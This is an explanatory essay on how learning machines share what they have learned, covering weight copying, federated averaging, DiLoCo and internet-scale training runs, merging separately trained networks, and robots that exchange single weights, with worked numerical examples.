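# Machines That Share What They Have Learned and Act as One

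## What machines can share and what acting as one means

A machine that learns, whether it is a robot, a phone, a vehicle or an AI model in a data centre, stores what it has learned in a form that other machines can copy. In most current systems this is a long list of numbers, and in some it is program code. A compatible machine can load the numbers or code and immediately do what the first machine took days or months to learn. Engineers have transferred them between machines by infrared light, by radio and over ordinary computer networks. People cannot share skills this way, since a violinist cannot copy the changes that practice has made in her brain into a pupil's.

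Part of the subject is technical and covers what passes between the machines, how large it is, and under what conditions the receiver can use it. The rest concerns the machines as a group. People readily speak of a thousand vehicles as one thing when they all run on the same learned numbers and each benefits from what the others have encountered on the road, but it is often unclear what they mean.

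### A network with two weights

Most of these machines learn with a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple elements called neurons, which loosely imitate brain cells. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on such networks, describes a neuron that detects a short vertical edge in a picture in an interview with Jon Stewart (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). The neuron receives the brightness of three pixels on the left and three on the right, and responds when the left side is bright and the right side dark. One pixel on each side is enough to show the arithmetic.

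Let L be the brightness of the left pixel and R that of the right one, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). The neuron computes

output = w₁ × L + w₂ × R

and gives 0 if the sum is negative. The multipliers w₁ and w₂ are the weights. With w₁ = +1 and w₂ = −1, a picture that is bright on the left and dark on the right gives 1, while a uniformly bright picture gives 1 − 1 = 0. The numbers that arise while the network handles one particular picture (here the two brightnesses and the output) are its activations. The next picture replaces them. The weights stay, and they fix how the network responds to any picture at all.

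The network can learn its weights from examples. Suppose both weights start at 0.2, and the network processes the picture with the bright left side. The output is 0.2 and the right answer is 1, so the network falls short by 0.8. A simple learning rule changes each weight by half the shortfall times the input on that weight: 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = +0.4 for the left weight, and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0 = 0 for the right one. This pair of changes, (+0.4, 0), is called the update. After the network applies it, the left weight is 0.6 and the same picture gives an output of 0.6, which is closer to 1. Training on many more pictures, including uniformly bright ones, would bring the weights near +1 and −1.

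Large networks, unlike this one, have many layers. Edge detectors feed neurons that respond to a pointed pair of edges, which might be a beak, and these feed a neuron for "bird". The extra layers make it harder to work out how to update the weights. One could nudge a single weight, check whether the answer improves, and go on to the next, but Hinton told Neil deGrasse Tyson, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, that this would take forever with a billion weights. Backpropagation, the standard method, uses calculus to send the error backwards from the output through the layers and finds the right direction of change for every weight in one pass.

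In the same conversation, Hinton tells a host that programmers can't write whatever they like into such a system. People write the code that adjusts the weights, but the weights themselves, a trillion numbers in a large model, come from the data, and "nobody quite knows how they work". Copying these numbers doesn't require understanding them, so an engineer can move a skill from one machine to another without being able to say what the skill consists of.

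### Data, messages and learned content

A warehouse robot that has learned to carry a load up a wet ramp without slipping can share three quite different things with another robot.

A machine that has learned something can send another the raw data: the camera pictures, the wheel speeds and the record of each slip. The receiver must then go through the training itself. The machine can also send a much shorter message in words, such as "slow down before the ramp when the floor is wet", and a robot that runs a language model may act on it straight away. But the words change only the receiver's activations, not its weights, so the effect ends when the text is no longer part of its input, unless someone trains the robot on it. Finally, the machine can send its changed weights. Once the receiver loads them, it responds as the sender would, without having to learn the skill again. From here on,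 "learned content" means whatever training has changed inside one machine and another can take over in this way: weights, some part of the weights, or program code that an automatic process has evolved.

Distillation, a common technique in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one, is a borderline case. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton: Living with Alien Beings* (2026), a summary of a lecture at Queen's University, gives Hinton's account of why this works so well for language models. The large model supplies a probability for each of some 32,000 possible next pieces of text, whereas an ordinary document supplies only the piece that came next. Even the tiny probabilities are informative, because they reflect facts such as that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than like a carrot. The small network still has to train on these probabilities before it can use what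 they contain, so by the test above, distillation is a very rich message. An advantage over copying weights is that the two networks need not have the same build.

### Hinton's comparison of digital and biological learners

Hinton regards the copying of weights as the decisive advantage of digital machines over brains. The abstract of his lecture of 2 June 2025, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, describes "multiple copies of exactly the same neural network". Each copy works through a different part of the data, and the copies then share what they have learned by averaging their weights. In a 2026 podcast interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he describes the same step as averaging updates. Each copy works out its own change to the weights, and all of them apply the average change.

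The two-weight network illustrates what he has in mind. Two copies start with weights of (0.2, 0.2). One processes the picture with the bright left side and computes the update (+0.4, 0), as before. The other processes the reverse picture, dark on the left and bright on the right, for which the correct answer is 0. Its output is 0.2, and its update is (0, −0.1). The average of the two updates is (+0.2, −0.05), so both copies move to (0.4, 0.15). Each copy now does better on both pictures, including the one it did not process. However, the first copy's output on its own picture rises only to 0.4, whereas it would have reached 0.6 without averaging.

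Hinton argues that brains cannot share knowledge by copying it because no two brains are alike. In an earlier abstract, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he distinguishes digital computers, which run exactly the same model on different pieces of hardware, from what he calls mortal computation, in which the learned knowledge exploits the quirks of one particular piece of hardware and dies with it. Brains do mortal computation, since a brain's connection strengths suit its own neurons and would be useless in another head. Running identical models on digital hardware requires a lot of energy and precise manufacture. Biological learners rely on teaching instead of copying. The pupil tries to produce the same outputs as the teacher, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

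In a public lecture in Hobart in January 2026, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton: AI and Our Future* (2026), Hinton compared the roughly 100 bits that a person conveys in a sentence with the billion bits that two digital machines share when they average their weights, a factor of ten million. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. At the six bits or so per word that he gave at Queen's University, 100 bits is about seventeen words.) His figure for machines varies from talk to talk. In the Bristol abstract, digital systems are "millions of times" more efficient at sharing, and in the summary of the Queen's lecture the figure is billions. In the podcast interview, copies with a trillion connections exchange of the order of a trillion bits, which is equivalent to ten billion sentences, or nearly 1,600 years of speech at one sentence every five seconds.

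These figures are estimates of how much can pass, not measurements. The machine figure grows with the size of the network, whether or not the copies have learned anything worth sharing. A copy that spent the day on pictures it already handled perfectly would still send a full-length update, nearly all of it zeros. The human figure can understate what is communicated, because a 100-bit sentence draws on what the speaker and listener already have in common. Hearing "the bridge is closed" can change a driver's whole route. The gap in bits is certainly enormous, but it doesn't tell us how much more the machines learn from each other than people do.

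The knowledge in large models is better evidence for the advantage. Hinton told Tyson that a big language model has roughly a trillion connections, about one per cent of the hundred trillion in a human brain, yet gets thousands of times more experience than a person, who lives for only two or three billion seconds. One set of weights can hold so much experience partly because many copies work through the data in parallel during training. When a million people use a chatbot at once, it also runs a million copies, but answering questions produces activations without changing the weights. The copies therefore learn nothing from one another unless the operator later trains the model on those conversations.

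The comparison depends on the word "exactly" in the Bristol abstract. Suppose a second manufacturer builds an edge detector but connects the right pixel to the first input and the left pixel to the second. After training, its weights are (−1, +1), and it does the same job as the detector with (+1, −1). Averaging the two gives (0, 0), a neuron that never responds to anything. Two networks can give the same output for every picture and still have weights that cancel each other, because a weight has meaning only in its place in a particular network. Copies avoid this problem because they start with the same weights in the same places. Two practical questions are how far copies can drift apart before averaging stops working and what to do with machines that were never copies.

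### How much there is to send

Even identical copies need a channel that can carry the weights. Computers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so a model with a trillion weights takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes. This is sixteen times Hinton's figure of a trillion bits, which allows one bit of information per connection. The table compares the time needed to send this model and smaller items over a fast link of 10 gigabits a second, such as a data centre might use, and a slow radio link of 1 megabit a second. One of these items is an adapter, a small set of added weights that gives a large model one skill or trait. Adapters vary in size, and the 100 million weights used here are only an example. The times assume a perfect link, with no data lost or resent.

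| Content | Size in bits | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, a trillion weights | 1.6 × 10^13 | about 27 minutes | about 185 days |
| Adapter, 100 million weights | 1.6 × 10^9 | 0.16 seconds | about 27 minutes |
| One sentence, at Hinton's figure | 100 | 10 nanoseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| One weight | 16 | 1.6 nanoseconds | 16 microseconds |

Over the slow link, a copy of the large model would need half a year to send its update and another half a year to fetch the average, so it could make about one exchange a year. The adapter takes as long over the slow link as the whole model takes over the fast one. A single weight is smaller than a sentence, but the message must also identify which of the trillion weights to replace, which takes another 40 bits.

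### Three kinds of unity

If the sending works and a thousand machines hold the same weights, we can ask whether they are one machine in a thousand places. That question combines at least three others: whether they have the same content, whether they decide jointly, and whether they are answerable as one.

Machines have the same content when their weights, or whatever else they have learned, are the same. They can still behave differently at a given moment. Two copies of the edge detector with identical weights give different outputs if one faces a bright left side and the other a bright right side. Machines decide jointly when what the group does depends on an exchange among its members, as when several robots settle which of them will take which shelf. They are answerable as one when a person or body treats their conduct as a single matter and directs praise, blame or a claim for damages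 to one party.

Machines that have learned the same things often also make decisions together. Hinton told Tyson about a medical system from Microsoft in which several copies of one AI play different roles and discuss a case. He said it diagnoses better than most doctors. The copies benefit from talking even though they have nothing to teach each other about medicine. But two hospitals could download the same weights and run them on separate, unconnected systems. Those systems would share content without making decisions together, and neither hospital would have reason to answer for the other's mistakes.

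At least one existing product lets models decide jointly without sharing what they have learned. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026), a company report by the SinapisAI Team, describes Mio ("Models in One"), a system that draws on a pool of independently developed models. For each task, Mio selects a suitable model or has several contribute at different stages, using the earlier results and the remaining budget to choose which to call next. No weights pass between the models. The company reports that a version of Mio had the highest average score and the lowest average cost of the methods compared on nine public benchmarks, though it ran the comparison itself. This is arguably a joint decision, because the result depends on what several models contribute and the user receives one answer, although a single component does the choosing. The design does not settle whether SinapisAI,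 the developers of the separate models or the user should be held responsible for a bad answer.

Machines can also be answerable as one without sharing what they have learned or making decisions together. A haulage firm might run old lorries from four manufacturers, each with its own driving software and none in contact with any other. If the firm has committed to pay for any damage the lorries do, a cyclist injured by any of them only needs to contact the firm.

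## Training apart and averaging weights over a network

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word would learn best from what people type, but that text includes passwords and private messages, and phones are often offline or on slow connections. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed leaving the text on the phones and collecting only what each phone's copy of a network had learned from it. Their method, federated averaging, lets copies pool their learning as Hinton describes, using ordinary networks and unreliable machines.

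### A round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. A central server picks some of the machines at random and sends them the current weights. Each of these machines trains on its own examples, changing the weights after every small batch, and may go through all its examples several times. It then sends its new weights back. The server takes their weighted mean, in which a machine counts in proportion to its number of examples, and the next round starts from the result. For every weight in the network, the server computes

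w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

where K machines take part, w_k is the value that machine k returns, n_k is its number of examples and n is the total number of examples on all of them.

Suppose three machines with 100, 300 and 600 examples return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 for the same weight. The shared value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.56. A plain mean would be about 0.43, because the machine with 100 examples would count as much as the one with 600.

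The machines could also send their updates instead of their weights. If the weight was 0.5 at the start of the round, the three updates are −0.3, −0.1 and +0.2. Their weighted mean is −0.03 − 0.03 + 0.12 = +0.06, which again takes the weight to 0.56. Averaging updates gives the same result as averaging weights, as long as all the machines start from the same point.

That common starting point greatly affects how well averaging works. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their weights. When both networks started from the same random weights, the average made far smaller errors on the full training set than either network alone. The average was much worse than either network when they started from different random weights. Federated averaging gives all the networks the same weights at the start of every round.

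Federated averaging has each machine take many training steps between exchanges because exchanges are limited. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at a megabyte a second or less, and to join only a few rounds a day, while charging and on free wi-fi. They compared the method with a simpler scheme in which each machine takes one step per round. In a simulation with 100 machines, each holding 600 shuffled images of digits, the simpler scheme took 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, while federated averaging took 18 with 1,200 small steps per machine per round. A larger simulation trained a next-word predictor with about 5 million weights on 10 million social media posts, grouped by author into more than 500,000 simulated machines. The simpler scheme took 820 rounds to predict 10.5% of the words correctly, and federated averaging took 35.

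Even if the text stays on the phone, the updates the phone sends can reveal some of it. McMahan and colleagues point out that in a simple model with a separate input for each word, the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words the user typed. The sum of many machines' updates to a denser network reveals much less, although attacks remain possible.

### Why machines with different data drift apart

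Shuffling the images makes the problem easy because every machine gets a fair sample of all ten digits. McMahan and colleagues also sorted the images so that most machines held only two different digits. The table shows the number of rounds needed to reach 99% accuracy for some of their settings.

| Steps per machine in each round | Rounds, shuffled images | Rounds, about two digits per machine |
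|---|---|---|
| 1 (the simple scheme) | 626 | 483 |
| 5 | 179 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 29 | 334 |
| 300 | 20 | 229 |
| 1,200 | 18 | 173 |

With sorted images, the best result is nearly ten times slower than with shuffled ones, and taking five steps per round is worse than taking one. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, traced the slowdown to "client drift", in which each machine moves towards the weights that suit its own data between exchanges. The average then moves towards the midpoint of these different sets of weights, which may not be the best set for all the data together.

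For example, suppose two machines, A and B, train a single weight w on equally many examples. A's error is w², which is lowest at w = 0. B's error is 4 × (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1 and is four times A's at the same distance from its best value. The mean of the two errors is lowest at w = 0.8, where it is 0.4. Let one training step move A a tenth of the way to 0 and B four tenths of the way to 1, in proportion to the steepness of their errors. If they average after every step, the shared value settles at 0.8, where A's move down by 0.08 cancels B's move up by 0.08.

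If the machines instead take ten steps between exchanges, the shared value settles at about 0.6, because B nearly reaches 1 after five or six steps and gains little from the rest, while A keeps moving towards 0. If each machine trains until it can improve no further, they return 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. The mean error is then 0.625, more than 50% above the lowest possible, and more rounds don't reduce it because every round produces the same average.

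Smaller steps reduce the drift but also slow the learning. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some slowdown is unavoidable on certain problems, where the error of federated averaging falls no faster than the inverse square of the number of rounds. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore takes at least ten times as many rounds, even if every machine joins every round and uses all its data at each step. The size of the slowdown depends on how much the direction in which the data would move the weights differs from machine to machine.

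Their remedy, SCAFFOLD, adds a correction to each local step. Each machine stores an estimate of the slope of its own error, and the server stores the mean of these estimates. At every step the machine subtracts its own estimate and adds the mean. In the example, at w = 0.8, the slope is +1.6 for A and −1.6 for B, with a mean of 0. After correction both machines have a slope of 0, so they stay at 0.8 however many steps they take. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) likewise defines the ideal correction as the one that makes each machine's corrected slope zero at the shared optimum. SCAFFOLD requires each machine to keep its estimate between rounds and send the change in it along with the update, which doubles the length of the messages.

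How much drift matters depends on the data. Giving each machine examples of only two digits was a deliberately extreme test. McMahan and colleagues also trained a network to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with one simulated machine for each of 1,146 speaking roles. Federated averaging needed only 41 rounds with this split, compared with 192 when they shuffled the lines and divided them evenly among the machines. They suspect that a few roles with very many lines made long local training especially useful.

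### Robot arms that learned to open doors

A robot gathers experience slowly because it can make only one attempt at a time, and a physical task such as opening a door can't be rushed. In the autumn of 2016, *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) described three sets of experiments at Google and its sister companies in which several robot arms learned together. In one set, the arms pushed household objects around a bin, and their data trained a shared network to predict what their cameras would show next. The other two sets involved opening doors.

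In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016) trained two seven-jointed robot arms, without demonstrations, to hook a door handle and pull the door open. Each arm varied its movements at random and received a score that rose as the hook neared the handle and as the door opened. The arms sent a record of every action and its result to a central server, which trained one network on the pooled records and sent back updated weights at the start of each attempt. After about two and a half hours, the network opened the door in all 20 trials. A single arm needed well over four hours to reach the same success rate.

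Two arms practising for two and a half hours add up to five arm-hours, so pooling clearly saved waiting time but may have saved little or no practice. When the same researchers had arms reach for points in space, two arms learned much faster than one, but four were not much faster than two. They suggest that the speed of training on the server can limit how much extra experience helps.

In this experiment the arms sent raw data and received learned content. *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search* (Yahya, Li and colleagues, 2016) came closer to federated averaging. It used four arms, each with a camera over its shoulder and its own door to practise on. A person first guided each arm through the movement by hand. The computer attached to each arm then trained the shared network on that arm's trials and sent only updates to the server, since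 these were much smaller than the camera images and joint recordings. The computers sent updates while the arms went on practising, rather than in rounds, so none had to wait for the slowest.

Yahya and colleagues tested the resulting network in 50 trials per arm on a door with a handle that none of the arms had practised on. All four arms opened it in most positions. When the researchers moved one arm's camera by four or five centimetres, the success rate was 52% or 54%, depending on the direction. A network trained on one arm and one door failed with the new door and with the moved camera.

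The comparison changes two things at once, the number of arms and the variety of doors. One arm that had practised on several doors in turn might also have coped with a new handle, though training would have taken longer. The experiment supports the view that varied experience makes a skill carry over to new cases, and that several robots in different places can gather that experience quickly. The arms were all of the same build. Yahya and colleagues suggest that robots of different kinds could share the part of a network that interprets images, for example, while each keeps its own part for controlling its joints.

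### Rare exchanges and a second optimiser

Training language models poses a similar problem on a larger scale. Ordinarily, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of text and exchange their results after every step, so they have to be at one site with very fast cables. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, Distributed Low-Communication, for training on several smaller groups of chips with poor connections between them. It is a variant of federated averaging that takes far more local steps and uses the average differently.

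In DiLoCo, each group of chips acts as one machine with a complete copy of the model. Each machine takes 500 training steps on its own share of the text using AdamW, a standard optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights). The machines then average the changes they have made since the last exchange. Instead of applying this average directly to the shared weights, as federated averaging would, DiLoCo passes it to a second optimiser, which runs once per exchange and determines how far the shared weights move.

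The second optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which gives extra weight to changes that keep pointing the same way. For each weight it keeps a running total, made up of a fraction of the old total plus the newest mean change. It then moves the weight by the newest change plus the same fraction of the new total. Take a fraction of one half and a mean change of +0.06, as in the three-machine example. In the first round the total is 0.06 and the weight moves by 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09. If the mean change is +0.06 again, the total rises to 0.09 and the weight moves by 0.105. The moves approach 0.12, twice the plain average, for as long as the machines keep agreeing. Should the changes reverse direction, old and new partly cancel in the total. (In practice a further setting scales every move up or down.)

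Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model of 150 million weights that had already gone through 24,000 steps of ordinary training. Eight machines took another 64,000 steps each and exchanged changes 128 times. They measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Ordinary training on the same amount of text reached 15.30, though it exchanged changes at every step and so communicated 500 times as much. A single machine that took eight times as many steps in a row did better than either, at 14.72, but needed eight times as long.

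The researchers tuned the second optimiser and left the other settings as they were, so it is safer to conclude that DiLoCo roughly matched ordinary training than that it beat it. Drift did surprisingly little harm. In the main experiment the machines got different kinds of text, and the final perplexity was about the same as the 15.08 reached with randomly mixed text. Perhaps any two large collections of English web pages have much more in common than images of a 3 and a 7. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Plain averaging, however, did poorly as the outer step.

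None of these models had more than 400 million weights, which was small for a language model even in 2023. Google has continued the work, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lists McMahan as an adviser. But groups outside Google have run the largest tests over the public internet.

### The largest runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest well-documented run of this kind. It produced a language model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The company Covenant AI let anyone with a suitable cluster of chips join or leave at any time, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20, and at least 70 contributed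 over the whole run. A checking program selected whose changes to include, partly to keep out corrupted ones. When fewer participants turned up than planned, the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule.

Each participant trained for 20 minutes (30 steps), then spent an average of 70 seconds on the exchange, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time. Up to 14 invited participants had earlier used DiLoCo's method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. They trained for about 38 minutes before each exchange, which took 8.3 minutes.

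Heavy compression cut each participant's message from 288 gigabytes to about 2. From every block of 4,096 weights, a participant sent only the 64 largest changes, each rounded to 2 bits, plus 12 bits to give its position. It kept the remainder and added most of it to its changes in the next round, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent. The outer step was a plain average, without Nesterov momentum. That seems to conflict with what Douillard and colleagues found, but models have much less time to drift in 30 local steps than in 500, and the stored remainders also carry past changes forward.

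Lidin and colleagues report connection speeds of at most 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These speeds are hard to reconcile with the reported 70 seconds, because with 20 contributors each participant must fetch 19 messages of 2 gigabytes, which takes about ten minutes at 500 megabits a second. The reported time would nearly fit if the limits were in megabytes, or if they applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips. In either case, the links were far slower than those inside a data centre, but perhaps faster than an ordinary office connection.

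The model's quality was compared with that of others on multiple-choice tests. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, HellaSwag involves picking the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives about 25 on MMLU.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Where trained | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
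|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2 | 63.7 | 31.1 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Data centre | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |

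Covenant-72B is clearly the best of the three internet-trained models and about level with the two from data centres. But the models also differ in their text and training recipes, so the table can't show how much training apart lowers the scores. A last phase of training on selected text, over a quarter of it instructions, may explain some of the MMLU score. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the compression method, gives 61.1 on MMLU for its 72-billion-weight model, possibly from before that phase. A better test would be to train the same model on the same text in one data centre. Lidin and colleagues mention such comparisons only at small scale, where their method did better on some of the tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 does not bring internet training close to the best current models.

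*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model with 107 billion weights over a network of 1 gigabit a second, and calls it the largest known model trained on decentralised clusters. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company that worked on the project with China Mobile, objected in a press release to the attention Covenant-72B was getting and pointed out that its own model was 48% larger and eight months older. The company describes the connections as ordinary internet, but the paper specifies only the network's speed. 0G Labs also said in the release that it had begun retraining the model in public and would publish the weights and test results when it finished. Until outsiders can test those weights, the project is better evidence of how large a model can be trained this way than of how good the model is.

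Each participant in the 72-billion-weight run needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are data-centre hardware, so the run linked small clusters, not home computers. A June 2026 run by a project called Pluralis did include gaming machines among thousands of mixed chips, but its model had only 8 billion weights. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer, therefore goes too far when it cites both runs as proof that every major objection to decentralised training has been overcome.

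### One model from many machines

Every participant in the 72-billion-parameter run held the same weights right after an exchange, but twenty minutes later their weights all differed because each had trained on different text. Only the shared model persisted between exchanges, and each exchange updated it.

It is less clear whether the contributors decided anything jointly. Each shared weight depends on what all of them sent, but a formula fixed in advance combined their changes, and the exchange determined only the weights. No participant's machine had to respond to what another was doing at the time.

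Even this exchange stops when training ends. Covenant AI has released its model for anyone to download, so a copy can run on a computer that took no part in the training. The clusters that helped train the model don't have to run it. Robots that trained together don't have to act together either. The four robot arms in Yahya and colleagues' experiment opened the test door one at a time, each using its own camera. To carry a door together, two of the arms would have to adjust to each other's pull, which they had never practised.

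## Passing on one skill or one part of a program

Federated averaging combines everything the machines have learned, but often a machine needs only one thing from another. A robot that drives well may lack only the skill of opening doors, and averaging its whole network with a door-opening robot's could make its driving worse. Engineers can instead pass on a small part of what one machine has learned, such as a few weights or one branch of a program. That part still has to work within the receiving machine's network or program. Even networks with the same architecture can fail to match, much as the two edge detectors with swapped inputs cancelled out when averaged.

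### Two identical skills that cancel out

Take a network A with one input, x, and two neurons between the input and the output, called hidden neurons. Let relu(x) stand for x when x is positive and for 0 otherwise. The network computes

A(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x)

For x = 3 this gives 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −2 it gives 0 − 2 = −2, so the output always equals the input. Network B is the same network with its two hidden neurons swapped. In the table, "in" is the weight between the input and a hidden neuron, and "out" is the weight between that neuron and the output.

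| Network | First neuron, in | First neuron, out | Second neuron, in | Second neuron, out | Output for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| B | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged network outputs 0 for every input, even though A and B always give the same answers. The neurons can end up swapped without anyone intending it, because training usually starts from random weights and chance determines which hidden neuron handles the positive inputs. Ten neurons in a layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the network gives the same outputs in all of them as long as each neuron keeps its connections.

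The simplest remedy is to start all the machines from the same network. The neurons then tend to keep the same roles across machines, which probably explains why McMahan and colleagues could successfully average two digit recognisers only when they shared a starting point.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) proposed merging networks that have already trained separately by first reordering the neurons of one to match the other. One of their methods compares weights. It scores a neuron in A against a neuron in B by multiplying their "in" weights, multiplying their "out" weights, and adding the two products. A's first neuron scores (+1 × −1) + (+1 × −1) = −2 with B's first and (+1 × +1) + (+1 × +1) = +2 with B's second. A's second neuron scores +2 with B's first. The best match therefore swaps B's neurons, after which the average of the two networks is identical to A.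 In a deep network, reordering one layer changes the order in which its outputs reach the next, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly until no reordering improves the match. The researchers used this approach to merge separately trained image recognisers without loss, but only when the layers were very wide.

Equivalent networks can also differ in scale. If a neuron's "in" weight doubles and its "out" weight halves, the output stays the same, because 0.5 × relu(2x) = relu(x). Averaging this neuron with the original gives weights of 1.5 and 0.75, which make the output 12.5% too large, and reordering the neurons can't correct this. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) extends the matching beyond reordering, for example to rotations that mix neurons. This allowed the researchers to merge separately trained GPT-2 language models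 with little or no loss, and to align networks whose layers had different widths. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is small by current standards.

Even after matching, merging two networks blends everything they could do, so passing on one skill requires a unit smaller than a whole network.

### Robots that broadcast one weight at a time

The smallest part of a program that machines can pass on is a single weight. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) put eight robots, each 12 centimetres across, in a pen of 130 by 200 centimetres, where they had to reach a lamp in the middle. When a robot arrived, a built-in routine moved it to a random place at the edge of the pen to start again. The robots' weights changed only when they received new ones from each other over short-range infrared, not through learning from their own attempts.

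Each robot had a network with four weights, all whole numbers from −8 to 7, so there were 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 65,536 possible settings. The sensor input was 1 if the left light sensor was brighter than the right one, and 0 otherwise. Each of the two motors ran at

speed = a × input + b

where a and b were that motor's own two weights. A motor therefore had only two speeds, b and a + b. A robot turns towards the lamp if its left motor is the faster one when the right side is brighter, and its right motor when the left side is.

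A running score called energy, between 10 and 255, recorded each robot's success. It was separate from electric power, which came from the floor. Reaching the lamp added 127 to the score, and each broadcast subtracted 1. In every cycle of its program, a robot drew a random number up to 255 and broadcast if its energy was higher. The broadcast contained one of the robot's four weights, picked at random and changed by −1, 0 or +1. A robot less than about 4 centimetres away could receive it. The receiver also drew a random number, and overwrote its own corresponding weight only if its energy was lower than that number.

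Successful robots thus sent more often and accepted less often. Suppose one robot has an energy of 200 and its neighbour has 50. The chance that the first robot broadcasts is about 200/255 = 0.78, and the chance that the second accepts is about 1 − 50/255 = 0.80. Multiplying the two gives about a 63% chance that each attempt transfers a weight, provided the signal arrives. In the opposite direction the chance is (50/255) × (1 − 200/255), or about 4%. Weights are about fifteen times as likely to pass from the more successful robot to the less successful one as the other way. The robots didn't have to compare scores or confirm that a message had arrived.

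A single weight can fail to fit in much the same way as a neuron. Suppose the sender's left motor has a = −6 and b = 7, so it slows from 7 to 1 when the left side is brighter, which helps the robot turn left. The receiver has a = +3 and b = 1. If it accepts only the 7, its left motor speeds up from 7 to 10 when it should slow down. The −6 may well arrive later, but until then the robot is worse off. The robot also keeps its old energy when it accepts a weight, so for a while it still broadcasts at the rate set by its earlier success. Watson and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that the new setting usually resembles the old one, so keeping the old energy may save testing time.

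All the weights started at 0, which left the motors off. The researchers placed the robots close together. With the minimum energy of 10, even a robot that had never reached the lamp would broadcast in about 4% of its cycles. In six runs of 140 minutes each, the eight robots together averaged about four visits to the lamp a minute within the first 20 minutes. They eventually made more visits than robots whose weights the researchers had tuned by hand, which were also run six times.

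Watson and colleagues report p = 0.935, which they describe as the probability that the evolved robots outperform the hand-designed ones. If they mean that luck alone would produce such a difference 6.5% of the time, the result just misses the usual 5% threshold. If 0.935 is an ordinary p-value, it is no evidence of a difference. The advantage is not statistically significant on either reading. Still, the experiment shows that robots exchanging single weights, without a central computer, can start from nothing and end up about as good as a careful manual design.

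The hand-tuned robots moved towards the lamp in alternating curves, while many of the evolved ones kept turning in the same direction and looped towards it. The looping robots could go faster, although their route looks less direct. The researchers had to run the hand-tuned robots below top speed because the light sensors took readings too rarely. The equipment could not record the exchanges between robots, so no one can trace which robot's weights spread.

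In many later experiments, robots send some or all of their weights to their neighbours, often with an estimate of their own performance. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2024), in *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots*, point out that the weights in such a group compete to be copied. The weights that spread help the group only if each robot's score reflects what it contributes to the common task. In the pen with the lamp, a setting that made a robot shove others aside could raise that robot's energy and spread, even if the total number of visits fell.

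### Phones that exchange branches of programs

A piece of program code can be more self-contained than a weight. In *Genetic Programming for Smart Phone Personalisation* (Valencia, Haak and colleagues, 2014), phones evolved small programs and swapped them. In genetic programming, a phone tries out a population of programs, scores each for fitness, and makes the next generation from the best ones by changing them at random and exchanging pieces between two programs.

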